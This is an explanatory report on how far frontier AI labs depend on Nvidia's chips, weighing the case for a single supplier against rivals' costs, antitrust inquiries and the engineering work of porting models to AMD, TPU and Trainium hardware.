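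Anthropic has since moved partly back towards Nvidia. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's fleet had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The most likely reason for the deal is that the site was already running when computing was scarce. A lab that can use any chip can take whatever is available soonest, which in this case was Nvidia's.

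It matters that Anthropic's non-Nvidia chips can train models as well as serve them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. Inference may be two-thirds of computing across the industry, as Deloitte projected, but a chip that could only do inference would not be usable for most of what Anthropic spends on computing.

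Much of the computing capacity Anthropic has announced isn't running yet. The large TPU expansion it signed with Google and Broadcom in April starts in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Amazon may supply 5 gigawatts, and Anthropic expected nearly 1 of them by the end of 2026. The news site Forkast reports a further 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips. Anthropic has also asked SK Hynix about memory for an accelerator of its own, but has given few details of the design.

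**Google DeepMind** depends on Nvidia least. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*, and Google serves them on TPUs too. At the end of 2025 Google owned more AI computing power than any other company, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI attributes that lead to the TPU. DeepMind probably uses a little under half of Google's computing power, because Google rents out a large part and uses some for other things, such as recommending videos. In a sense DeepMind relies on one family of chips as heavily as any lab does, since nearly everything it does runs on TPUs, but its parent company designs them. Google has begun working with Marvell as well as Broadcom on new versions, so it seems worried about relying on a single design partner.

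**OpenAI** has announced the most alternatives to Nvidia but still does nearly all its work on Nvidia's chips. 钛媒体's *黄仁勋现身GTC时，阿莫迪的“扫黄联盟”又出狠招*, an article from a Chinese technology site, lists 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom, 2 gigawatts of Trainium and 750 megawatts from Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a dinner plate. The total, 18.75 gigawatts, is almost ten times the capacity OpenAI had running at the end of 2025. Outside forecasts put its whole fleet at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Even if every chip it added this year had come from Nvidia's rivals, most of the 18.75 gigawatts would still not be installed.

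OpenAI already serves some of its users on Cerebras machines. Jalapeño, the first chip from its partnership with Broadcom, should reach data centres before the end of the year. The chip will only run inference at first, and OpenAI will keep training on Nvidia GPUs. Broadcom expects to update the chip in 2028, so OpenAI is unlikely to train a leading model on its own chips before then. By the tests for a second source, OpenAI has the beginnings of one for inference but none in proven use for its largest training runs.

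**Meta** looks similar, except that its in-house inference chip, MTIA, is already in large-scale use. Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, up from 11% the year before. It inferred the rise partly from Meta's total capital spending, because without a rise, Nvidia would have been getting a shrinking share of Meta's fast-growing AI budget. Meta has since committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and it has bought AMD's accelerators since at least 2024. It has also signed with the chip designer Qualcomm. Yet Meta's spending on Nvidia rose again in the months before August 2026, according to the Bloomberg article. Other suppliers haven't reduced Meta's purchases from Nvidia so far, though those purchases might have risen faster without them.

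**xAI**, now part of SpaceX, is the clearest case of a lab with a single source. Nearly all the computing it owns is in Colossus 1 and 2 in Memphis, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. It trained an earlier model, Grok 2, on chips owned by Oracle. The company has been expanding Colossus 2 towards 1.4 million H100-equivalents while renting out Colossus 1. xAI could also buy AMD's chips, so Nvidia is its single source but not its sole source.

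**Microsoft** is Nvidia's largest customer. Epoch AI puts its purchases at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, which would be around $40 billion. Microsoft uses some of those chips to run OpenAI's models for its customers and rents others to companies through its cloud. It bought many of the accelerators AMD sold in 2024 and has its own Maia chip, but it makes far fewer Maias than Google makes TPUs. It is unclear how much computing Microsoft's own model developers use.

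Smaller labs rarely disclose what mix of chips they use, so the best evidence comes from the clouds they rent from. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud, had about half a million GPUs at the end of 2025, and nearly all of its fleet is Nvidia's. Some smaller clouds are adding rivals' chips, including Cirrascale, which runs 25 data centres, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. The article appeared in November 2026, during the 11 days between the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but it dates the shift to before he left. Amazon's lesser-known lab is unusual because it is part of a company that designs its own chips. Its new model, Ergo, answers users on two versions of Amazon's latest Trainium system.

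### Nvidia's rivals are also its customers

Amazon and Google have the strongest alternatives to Nvidia's chips but still buy them in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $18 billion. That estimate extends analysts' figures from 2024 and early 2025 and assumes the two companies bought about the same amount, so it could be off by several percentage points. But each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, so a much lower figure is unlikely.

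Neither company has stopped since. Amazon sends about a quarter of its capital spending to Nvidia, the Bloomberg article reports. In August 2026, Amazon said it would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to 钛媒体. Even if each were only as powerful as a GB200, together they would equal about 5 million H100s, as much computing power as Google owned in total at the end of 2025. In autumn 2026, both companies' clouds began offering Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

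Amazon and Google buy most of these chips for their cloud customers. A company that rents computing from Amazon has often written its software for Nvidia's chips, and a cloud without them would lose that business. Google may also have a supply problem. One industry analyst claims that it can't get enough TPUs and has had to fill the gap with GPUs. So neither company is trying to do without Nvidia, though their own chips give them some choice over how much they buy from it.

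### Who is single-sourced

xAI is single-sourced for everything it does. OpenAI and Meta are single-sourced for training their best models and have at least one other chip at work in inference. Microsoft has qualified alternatives but relies on Nvidia for the bulk of its computing. Anthropic has second sources for both jobs, in quantity, and DeepMind barely needs Nvidia, although it would struggle without the TPU.

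Nvidia's share of the whole market is a poor guide to how much individual labs depend on it. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia had supplied more than 13 million of them, or about two-thirds. Among the labs with the clearest evidence, OpenAI and xAI got close to 100% of their computing from Nvidia, Anthropic probably got less than half, and DeepMind got far less than that. The five best-supplied labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing, so the market-wide share mostly reflects other demand, including advertisers' recommendation systems and companies that rent a few racks.

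The alternatives are also concentrated among a few users. Google uses a large part of its TPUs itself. If Trainium2 supplied half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic alone was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Those chips lower Nvidia's share of the world total, but most other labs can't use them. A new lab that wants accelerators next quarter and has no arrangement with Google or Amazon would buy on the merchant market, where Nvidia's share was about 93% outside China.

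## Why buying from one supplier can make sense

xAI runs entirely on Nvidia's chips although it could buy AMD's, and OpenAI still trains only on Nvidia's. Both have strong engineers and enormous hardware bills, so they have probably not overlooked the alternatives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made most of the case for a single supplier in an April 2026 interview with a podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*. He was selling his own chips, but several of his reasons would hold for any supplier in Nvidia's position.

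### The case for one supplier

A lab that buys complete racks gets parts that one company has already made work together, and it can go to that company if the rack runs slowly. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and send each word fragment through only a few of them. These networks sit on different chips, so the chips exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia's NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack. Because Nvidia also designs the network and the software, it can move some of the arithmetic into the network.

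That is a good reason not to assemble a system from parts, but a weaker reason to avoid a second supplier, because Google and Amazon also build large connected systems. The best system also depends on the model. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who heads that chip research firm, says that the Chinese lab DeepSeek shaped its model's experts to suit Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, and that Google's TPUs struggle to run the resulting model. He also thinks OpenAI's models, which use a smaller part of their weights for each word, suit different hardware from Anthropic's denser ones. A lab that has designed its models around Nvidia's chips will therefore find that they run best on those chips.

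Nvidia also releases a new generation almost every year. Huang promised Vera Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028, and said buyers could count on the cost of a token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes) falling tenfold each year. A company planning a data centre two years ahead can use this schedule, but some of the advertised gains are smaller than they sound. *Jensen Huang Says 'Not One Company' Can Match NVIDIA's Performance Per Dollar* (South, 2026) cites Nvidia's results on MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, in which a GB200 NVL72 produced up to 30 times as much output as an older H200 system. The newer system had 72 GPUs and the older one 8, so the gain per GPU was a little over threefold.

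A yearly release schedule also lowers the value of the chips a buyer already has, and a buyer with one supplier depends on that supplier to stay on schedule. During Huang's brief absence in November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the roadmap was on track, and customers who bought only from Nvidia had to rely on her assurance. Rivals may eventually keep a similar pace, since Broadcom expects to update OpenAI's chip every year after 2028.

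If all of a lab's machines are alike, any job can run on any of them. Suppose training and inference each need 60,000 chips at their peak, but only 40,000 when the other is busiest. One shared pool of 100,000 chips covers both. If training and inference run on different kinds of chip, the lab needs 60,000 of each, or 20% more in total. Identical machines are also easier to replace, because any spare can take over when one fails. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an average of one hardware failure about every ten hours in a 3,000-GPU training cluster.

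Even an all-Nvidia fleet usually contains two or three chip generations with different memory and racks, so its chips aren't really interchangeable. Software like Anthropic's can spread jobs across different kinds of chips, but a smaller lab probably couldn't build such software.

Some buyers seem to believe that loyal customers get scarce chips sooner, but Huang denies this. He told Patel that Nvidia fills orders in the order it receives them, serves someone else first only if a buyer's data centre isn't ready, and never sells to the highest bidder. If so, a buyer gains by forecasting its needs and ordering early, which it could do with Nvidia and AMD at the same time, so faster access is not a reason to buy from only one of them. But Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says even free AI chips from his competitors can't beat Nvidia's GPUs* cites earlier reports that customers were scared to talk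 to rival chipmakers in case Nvidia delayed their orders. If loyalty does bring earlier access, it isn't entirely voluntary, because customers risk delays by buying elsewhere.

Nvidia's chips should also be cheaper to borrow against, which matters especially to neoclouds, the young companies such as CoreWeave that buy chips in order to rent them out. A lender has to consider who else could use the chips if the borrower failed. Another user for an Nvidia GPU is easy to find because every large cloud offers them and, by Huang's count, there are tens of thousands of AI companies, most of which he says build on Nvidia. Few firms could take over a rack of Trainium.

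However, some of the lenders' security comes from Nvidia. Patel cites reports that Nvidia has invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and promised it up to $6.3 billion of further support. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, the chips would also lose value just when borrowers were failing. The argument also matters little to a company that can borrow on its own credit. Alphabet, Google's parent, recently issued $28.7 billion in notes, according to *Why Alphabet and Amazon Will Always Need Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026).

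A lab's strongest reason to buy from one supplier may be to save its engineers' time. Every kernel they rewrite for another chip takes hours they could have spent on models. Nvidia also assigns its own engineers to the AI labs, and Huang said they often double the speed of a lab's software. A mature platform also makes debugging faster, because the fault is probably in the lab's own code and the engineers know where to look.

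Patel answered that Nvidia's biggest customers write their own kernels anyway. OpenAI, for instance, has its own kernel language, Triton. He also expects AI to get good at this work, because it is easy to check whether a kernel is correct and fast.

Whether a second source is worth the engineering time depends mostly on how much a lab spends on computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If a second source cut that by 10%, the saving would pay for well over a thousand engineers for those six months, at $1 million a year each. A lab that spent $50 million in the same period would save enough for about ten engineers, and porting could easily take all of them.

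### Would a free rival chip be too expensive?

At a Stanford event in 2024, the economist John Shoven asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether a rival could threaten the company with chips that were good enough and much cheaper. Huang replied that Nvidia's GPUs were so good that a competitor's chips wouldn't be cheap enough even if they were free. He said that people who buy and sell chips think about the price of chips, while people who run data centres think about the cost of operations. A free chip still takes up space and power, and it may take longer to put into service.

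A simple formula is enough to test this:

cost per unit of work = (price + lifetime power and hosting) ÷ relative output

Relative output is the amount of work a chip does compared with Nvidia's. Nvidia charges about $30,000 for its best accelerators, according to the Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives. If running one costs another $10,000, a figure assumed for illustration, Nvidia's chip costs $40,000 per unit of work. A free rival that costs the same to run is as cheap per unit only if it does at least a quarter as much work. If it does a fifth as much, each unit costs $50,000, and Huang's claim holds.

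The running cost in that example is invented, but published figures allow a rough estimate for a whole site. By Epoch AI's figures, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $44 billion, including $30 billion of computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years and the building fifteen, a third of the remaining $14 billion, or about $4.7 billion, covers the hardware's lifetime. Litowitz and colleagues put US industrial electricity at 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so five years at full power would add about $3.3 billion. That brings running costs to roughly $8 billion and the total to $38 billion. The lifetimes are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out staff, repairs and power for cooling.

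The table shows how much work a rival's hardware would have to do on the same gigawatt to match Nvidia's cost. It assumes that Nvidia's 75% gross margin applies to all its hardware and that the rival's hardware costs the same to make.

| Rival's hardware | Price | Total with running costs | Output needed, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything free | $0 | $8 billion | 21% |
| Only the accelerators free | $8.4 billion | $16.4 billion | 43% |
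| Sold at production cost | $7.5 billion | $15.5 billion | 41% |
| Sold at a 55% margin | $16.7 billion | $24.7 billion | 65% |
| Sold at a 65% margin | $21.4 billion | $29.4 billion | 77% |

The second row follows Huang's wording most closely, because a free chip doesn't come with free servers, switches and cables. A gigawatt could power at most 720,000 GPUs. At about $30,000 each, they would cost $21.6 billion, which leaves $8.4 billion for everything else. So the claim holds against a rival that does less than about 43% of the work. That includes many weak chips but probably not the TPU, since Google trains and serves Gemini on TPUs and could fill its data centres with GPUs instead.

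No rival gives its hardware away, so a more practical question is how much worse a rival's hardware can be when the rival charges for it. Patel suggested to Huang that if Nvidia keeps 70% of the price as margin, a rival only needs to be "not more than 70% worse". That is too generous, because the buyer still has to pay for power and the building even if the rival sells at production cost. As the third row shows, the rival can then be at most about 59% worse.

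Huang replied that custom chips save very little because the firms that help design them earn margins of about 65%. If so, a rival chip has to do more than three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia chip, as in the last row. According to the Bloomberg article, Nvidia's margin is about 20 points above its nearest rivals', which is closer to the fourth row. Google, which gets its TPUs at closer to cost, seems to do better than in either case.

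### When power is scarce

Cost per unit of work is the right measure for a lab that can always build another data centre, but many labs can't get the electricity to do so. A lab limited to one gigawatt wants as much output as possible from it, and a cheap, slow chip uses power that a better one could have used.

Suppose a rival sells its hardware for $15 billion, half Nvidia's price, and the hardware does 70% as much work on the same power. With $8 billion in other costs, the total is $23 billion, or about $33 billion for the amount of work Nvidia's hardware does for $38 billion. But a lab limited to one gigawatt would give up 30% of its output to save $15 billion. If the full output is worth more than $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, the lab should buy from Nvidia.

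This strengthens Huang's argument only if Nvidia's chips really do more work per watt than competing chips. He says Nvidia delivers the most tokens per watt in the world. But the gain of 35 to 50 times in energy efficiency that he cited to Patel is Blackwell's improvement over Nvidia's previous generation, so it doesn't show how Blackwell compares with a TPU.

A shortage of chips gives labs a reason to buy from a second supplier. A lab with a powered building but no chips to put in it would rather have a slower chip now than a faster one next year. According to the Bloomberg article, hyperscalers are adding data centres faster than the chip supply can keep up, which has made alternatives to Nvidia almost a necessity for them.

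### What independent tests show

Huang told Patel that nobody could show him a platform with better performance for its total cost. As evidence he pointed to InferenceMAX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that runs the same models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and estimates the cost per token. In its early rounds in late 2025, AMD came close to Nvidia on cost in some settings but fell well behind Nvidia's 72-GPU rack on the largest models.

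A chip's cost per token depends on how quickly it has to answer each user. Grouping many users' requests together raises the chip's output but slows each answer. The cheapest chip for overnight document processing can therefore be an expensive choice for live conversation, so a lab has to compare chips at the speed its users need.

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were both missing from the benchmark when Huang spoke. He took their absence as a sign of weakness, saying that nobody wanted to show up. He may be right, but Google and Amazon had other reasons to stay away, since at that point they mostly rented out their chips and didn't need to win over hardware buyers. The figures favoring their chips are also sellers' claims. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers using its custom chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Sirois reports. Huang has publicly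 challenged Amazon to demonstrate the 40% advantage it claims for Trainium.

Anthropic's choices are better evidence, because it can run its models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs or Trainium and pays for all of them. If Nvidia's chips were cheapest for every job, it would be odd for Anthropic to sign for several more gigawatts of TPUs, as it did in April 2026. Huang said Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that it used Google's and Amazon's chips because those companies had invested billions in it early on, when Nvidia wasn't in a position to. That explains how the relationship began, but it explains the April deal less well, because Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic by then.

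### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Huang regrets that Nvidia didn't invest in Anthropic sooner. He hadn't seen that AI labs, unlike other start-ups, needed more money than venture capitalists would provide. He told Patel that he wouldn't repeat the mistake. By April 2026 Nvidia had reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. It had also supported neoclouds including CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, and Huang said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help.

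Nvidia gets shares in return for an investment of this kind, so it isn't a discount. But a lab that needs both cash and chips may find it easier to get them from the same company, and a rival chipmaker without tens of billions to invest can't match the offer. Huang says Nvidia tries not to pick winners, so when it invests in one lab it invests in all of them. That policy addresses a lab's worry that Nvidia will favour its competitors, but it doesn't help AMD.

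Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic haven't so far stopped either from signing large deals for other companies' chips. Their remaining dependence on Nvidia looks mostly like a choice, or at least a result of how long it takes to switch. Neoclouds are in a weaker position because they need Nvidia's chips, and in some cases its money, and most of their customers have software written for its GPUs. If any buyers are under pressure to choose Nvidia, neoclouds are the most likely.

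### What competition authorities have examined

A seller can make it expensive to buy elsewhere without forbidding it. Suppose a buyer needs 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and gets 10% off if it buys nearly all of them from one seller. Buying everything there costs $2.7 billion. If the buyer moves 20,000 chips to a rival, it loses the discount and pays $2.4 billion for the other 80,000. To match the original total, the rival would have to sell its 20,000 chips for $300 million, or $15,000 each, which is half price even if they are equally good. This is why authorities care about discounts that depend on loyalty, even though customers like discounts.

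The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden's presidency. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. According to press reports in 2024, investigators were asking whether Nvidia charged customers more for networking equipment if they also bought AMD's or Intel's chips. Nvidia said then that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Huang's account of the order queue is in effect his reply to questions about how Nvidia allocates chips.

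In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories, and Enterprise Pragmatism*, Nvidia argues for its full system but says customers can buy only the parts they want. That doesn't fully answer the objection to bundling, because a seller can offer the parts separately and still price them so that the bundle is the only sensible choice.

Two of Nvidia's deals have drawn further questions. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs inference chips, and hired Groq's top executives. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose a licence to avoid the review that a purchase would have brought, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. This may be the most important of the American questions for anyone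 looking for a second source, since Groq was a possible one. The other deal is the purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Officials want to know whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It declined to comment on the inquiry.

Nvidia's financing may also cause it legal trouble. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that its arrangements for helping neoclouds buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. In November the German web magazine Dr. Web relayed a Semafor report that three Justice Department matters could involve Nvidia, one of them an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth 2026, *Semafor*). All of this was still under investigation.

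France may reach a decision first. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on the company. In a 2024 study, it warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. In July 2026 the authority's head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, said the case was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026).

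The European Commission has mostly dealt with Nvidia through merger reviews. In December 2024 it unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs. Around the same time it reportedly asked companies whether Nvidia bundled its GPUs with networking equipment. Stanciuc wrote in July 2026 that a French decision could become an early European reference point for AI chips, so the Commission evidently hadn't ruled on Nvidia's sales practices by then.

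China's case goes back to Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli firm whose networking products let thousands of processors work together. China's market regulator approved the deal in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of which it kept secret. The public conditions cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal*. Among other things, Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026).

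American export rules later made that condition awkward to meet. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and the terms of the Mellanox approval, and said it would investigate further. Nvidia said it complies with the law in all respects. The case is hard to separate from the trade dispute between the two governments, so it is weaker evidence about how Nvidia treats customers than a French ruling would be.

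Competition officials from the G7 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the key inputs to AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The French authority, one of the two hosts, had not yet ruled on Nvidia.

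## What it takes to run a model on another maker's chips

Huang's best argument for a single supplier was that porting takes engineers' time. Porting means making software written for one kind of chip run correctly and fast on another. It accounts for much of a lab's switching cost, which is everything the lab spends or loses by changing supplier, apart from the price of the new chips. The amount of work depends on how much of its software the lab has written for a particular chip.

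### The layers of software

Researchers usually write a model in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building neural networks. The two main ones are PyTorch, which Meta started, and JAX, from Google. A line of PyTorch that multiplies two grids of numbers doesn't specify a chip, so most of this code also works on other makers' chips. Both frameworks run on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, on TPUs and on Trainium, though PyTorch was developed mainly on Nvidia's chips and JAX on Google's.

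Below the framework, each maker has its own software:

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main platform | CUDA | ROCm | XLA | Neuron |
| Languages for kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | Part of XLA | Part of Neuron |

A compiler turns the framework's code into instructions for a particular chip. It also merges operations so that the chip reads its memory less often. The chipmaker supplies the compiler, but the compiler's rules may suit a different chip. PyTorch's rules reflect years of tuning on Nvidia hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Meta and AMD had to revise these rules when they moved the training of Meta's recommendation models to AMD's GPUs. These models choose the posts and ads people see.

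Kernels are the hardest layer to move. The new chipmaker will have its own versions of the ready-made ones, but the lab has to port the ones it wrote itself. AMD has a tool that translates CUDA into HIP, a close imitation of CUDA, and the result usually works but can be slow. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's current ones use groups of 64, so a kernel that hard-codes 32 can leave part of each group idle. TPUs and Trainium have quite different kernel languages, so a lab has to rewrite its CUDA kernels for them. Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, is more portable because it has compilers for several makers' chips.

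The software that moves data between chips also needs tuning. When Meta started, AMD's communication library was half as fast as Nvidia's. One reason was that a protocol suited to Nvidia's chips wrote data 128 bytes at a time. AMD's chips store data in 64-byte blocks, so each write was split across two. Changing to 64-byte packets doubled the speed of some exchanges. With this and similar changes, the engineers brought AMD's library to within 10 to 15% of the speed of Nvidia's.

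Finally, a lab needs tools to find slow kernels and failing chips. It may be able to keep its dashboards, but the measurements behind them come from the chipmaker's tools. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written kernels on Nvidia's chips and five other platforms. One of its checks could run only on Nvidia's chips, because the other platforms had no equivalent tool for recording what the hardware did.

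A small lab that runs someone else's model on open-source software may have written none of the code below the framework, so the new chip's maker and outside developers do most of the porting. Nvidia's biggest customers write many of their own kernels, so they have the skill to port their code but also have much more of it to port.

### Getting a first answer

The first step is to make the model produce any output at all. Meta now leaves much of this to AI agents, which compile the translated code, read the error messages and try fixes until it builds. If the code needs an Nvidia library that AMD doesn't have, an agent can write a substitute.

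Getting a popular open model to run on another maker's chips can be quick. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026, and within four days SemiAnalysis had benchmarked it on the MI355X, then AMD's newest GPU. It takes longer if the model has an unusual design. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, released in April 2026, mixes three kinds of attention, the operation that lets a model relate words to one another. It also sends each word fragment to a selection of 256 smaller networks, called experts. According to AMD, each of the model's unusual features breaks an assumption in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. A lab that changes its model's design may therefore have to redo part of the work of adapting it to the other maker's chips.

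### Getting the same answer

Chips from different makers rarely give exactly the same results, because they round differently and add numbers in a different order. Engineers therefore compare each operation's results with those of a trusted version and accept small differences. They also test the whole model, since small errors can build up. Even experienced labs find this difficult.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks while the company was serving it on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. One fault, unrelated to the choice of chip, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the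 wrong kind of server.

The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to word fragments that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was in Google's compiler, and it took much longer to understand. Claude picks each word fragment at random from the most probable candidates. Anthropic's software calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU works in 32 bits, and the compiler moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. The mixed precision produced slightly different numbers at different steps, so the steps could identify different fragments as the most probable, and sometimes the best candidate was dropped.

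Anthropic noticed the missing fragments in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers replaced the workaround with what they thought was a proper fix, which exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable fragments sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations had run before it and whether the debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

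Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked random. These faults occurred even though Anthropic had been running Claude on TPUs since at least the previous December. Each additional kind of chip gives a lab another set of faults to look for, and a change that is harmless on one can cause errors on another.

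AMD's software has had similar problems. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from July 2026, describes how combining two speed-ups cut the score of DeepSeek's R1 model on a school mathematics test from over 95% to almost zero. AMD fixed that problem. In another case, a kernel used memory it hadn't cleared, and the model wrote fluent answers that were all wrong. AMD patched it in June, but in one setup accuracy still fell from about 94% to 80% when the machines writing the answers handled exactly 64 requests at once. A lab that tested its model with 32 requests at a time would have missed the drop. AMD declined to make fixing it a priority.

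### Recovering the speed

A model ported to another maker's chip may give correct answers but still run very slowly. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*, the number of word fragments each GPU produced per second rose by up to 19 times on the same hardware in the three months after the first benchmark. The first result had badly understated what AMD's chip could do.

Meta found that rewriting a kernel to suit AMD's GPU can recover some of the missing speed. The GPU consists of eight smaller computing chips, which have to coordinate every update when thousands of threads try to update the same counter. This can make a kernel over ten times slower than on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200. Meta's engineers rewrote one such kernel so that each block of threads added up its own total before updating the shared counter once. This cut the number of updates from about a million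 to about a thousand, and the kernel ran more than four times as fast in the worst case.

The engineers also changed the models to use the larger memory of AMD's chips. AMD's MI350X, an air-cooled counterpart of the MI355X, has 288 gigabytes, compared with the B200's 180, so it can process more examples at once and store intermediate results that the B200 would have to recalculate. These changes made one model 1.26 times as fast, and together with better kernels they made it 1.5 times as fast as the direct port.

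Across ten of Meta's recommendation models, AMD's MI350X ended up averaging 101% of the speed of the same number of Nvidia B200s, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. But Meta capped the AMD chips at 1,000 watts and the Nvidia chips at 750, so by those limits the AMD chips did about three-quarters as much work per watt. Zhang and colleagues, who all work for Meta or AMD, consider power a small part of the total cost, but it may matter more to a lab with a fixed supply of electricity.

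The result is also weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because AMD's chip still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on plain matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. And it was about 30% slower on the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates for transformers, the design behind nearly all language models.

### Training at scale

Meta began running finished models on AMD's GPUs in 2024 but reported production training on them only in October 2026. By then, the models that could run on AMD's chips made up more than 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the computing they used. Training is harder to move because it also needs kernels that work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. It also puts more strain on the network, since every chip has to wait for the slowest. Researchers also start so many experimental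 runs that engineers can't tune the software for each one.

Meta uses tens of thousands of MI350X chips for this training, but almost every job runs on 128 or fewer. Zhang and colleagues also report training language models on clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs. That is an achievement for AMD, but a run the size of Grok 4's would be a much harder test of the network and of recovery from failures.

Anthropic's work with Amazon is the best evidence that a lab can move its largest training runs to another maker's chips. Anthropic did much of the work itself, writing low-level code for Amazon's Trainium chips and contributing to Amazon's Neuron software. 钛媒体 reports that engineers at the two companies speak almost every day, about everything from that code to the design of the next chip. Few other buyers could expect that much help from a supplier, or would have the engineers to use it.

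### Keeping it working

A port needs continuing work because the model, the framework and the chips keep changing. AMD's new MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD and its customers need new kernels for it and have to test later changes on both chips. Nvidia's Rubin differs much less from Blackwell. A lab that moves to AMD's current chips will therefore have to repeat some of that work for the next ones, probably more than if it had stayed with Nvidia.

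Open-source projects use automatic tests to block changes that break something. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, needs these tests on AMD's chips because someone improving it for Nvidia's chips can otherwise break it on AMD's without noticing. AMD wanted its blocking tests for vLLM to cover at least 90% of what Nvidia's cover by AMD's July 2026 conference, but it missed the target after managers took GPUs away from the team. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth as much computing power for its own software developers as Nvidia does.

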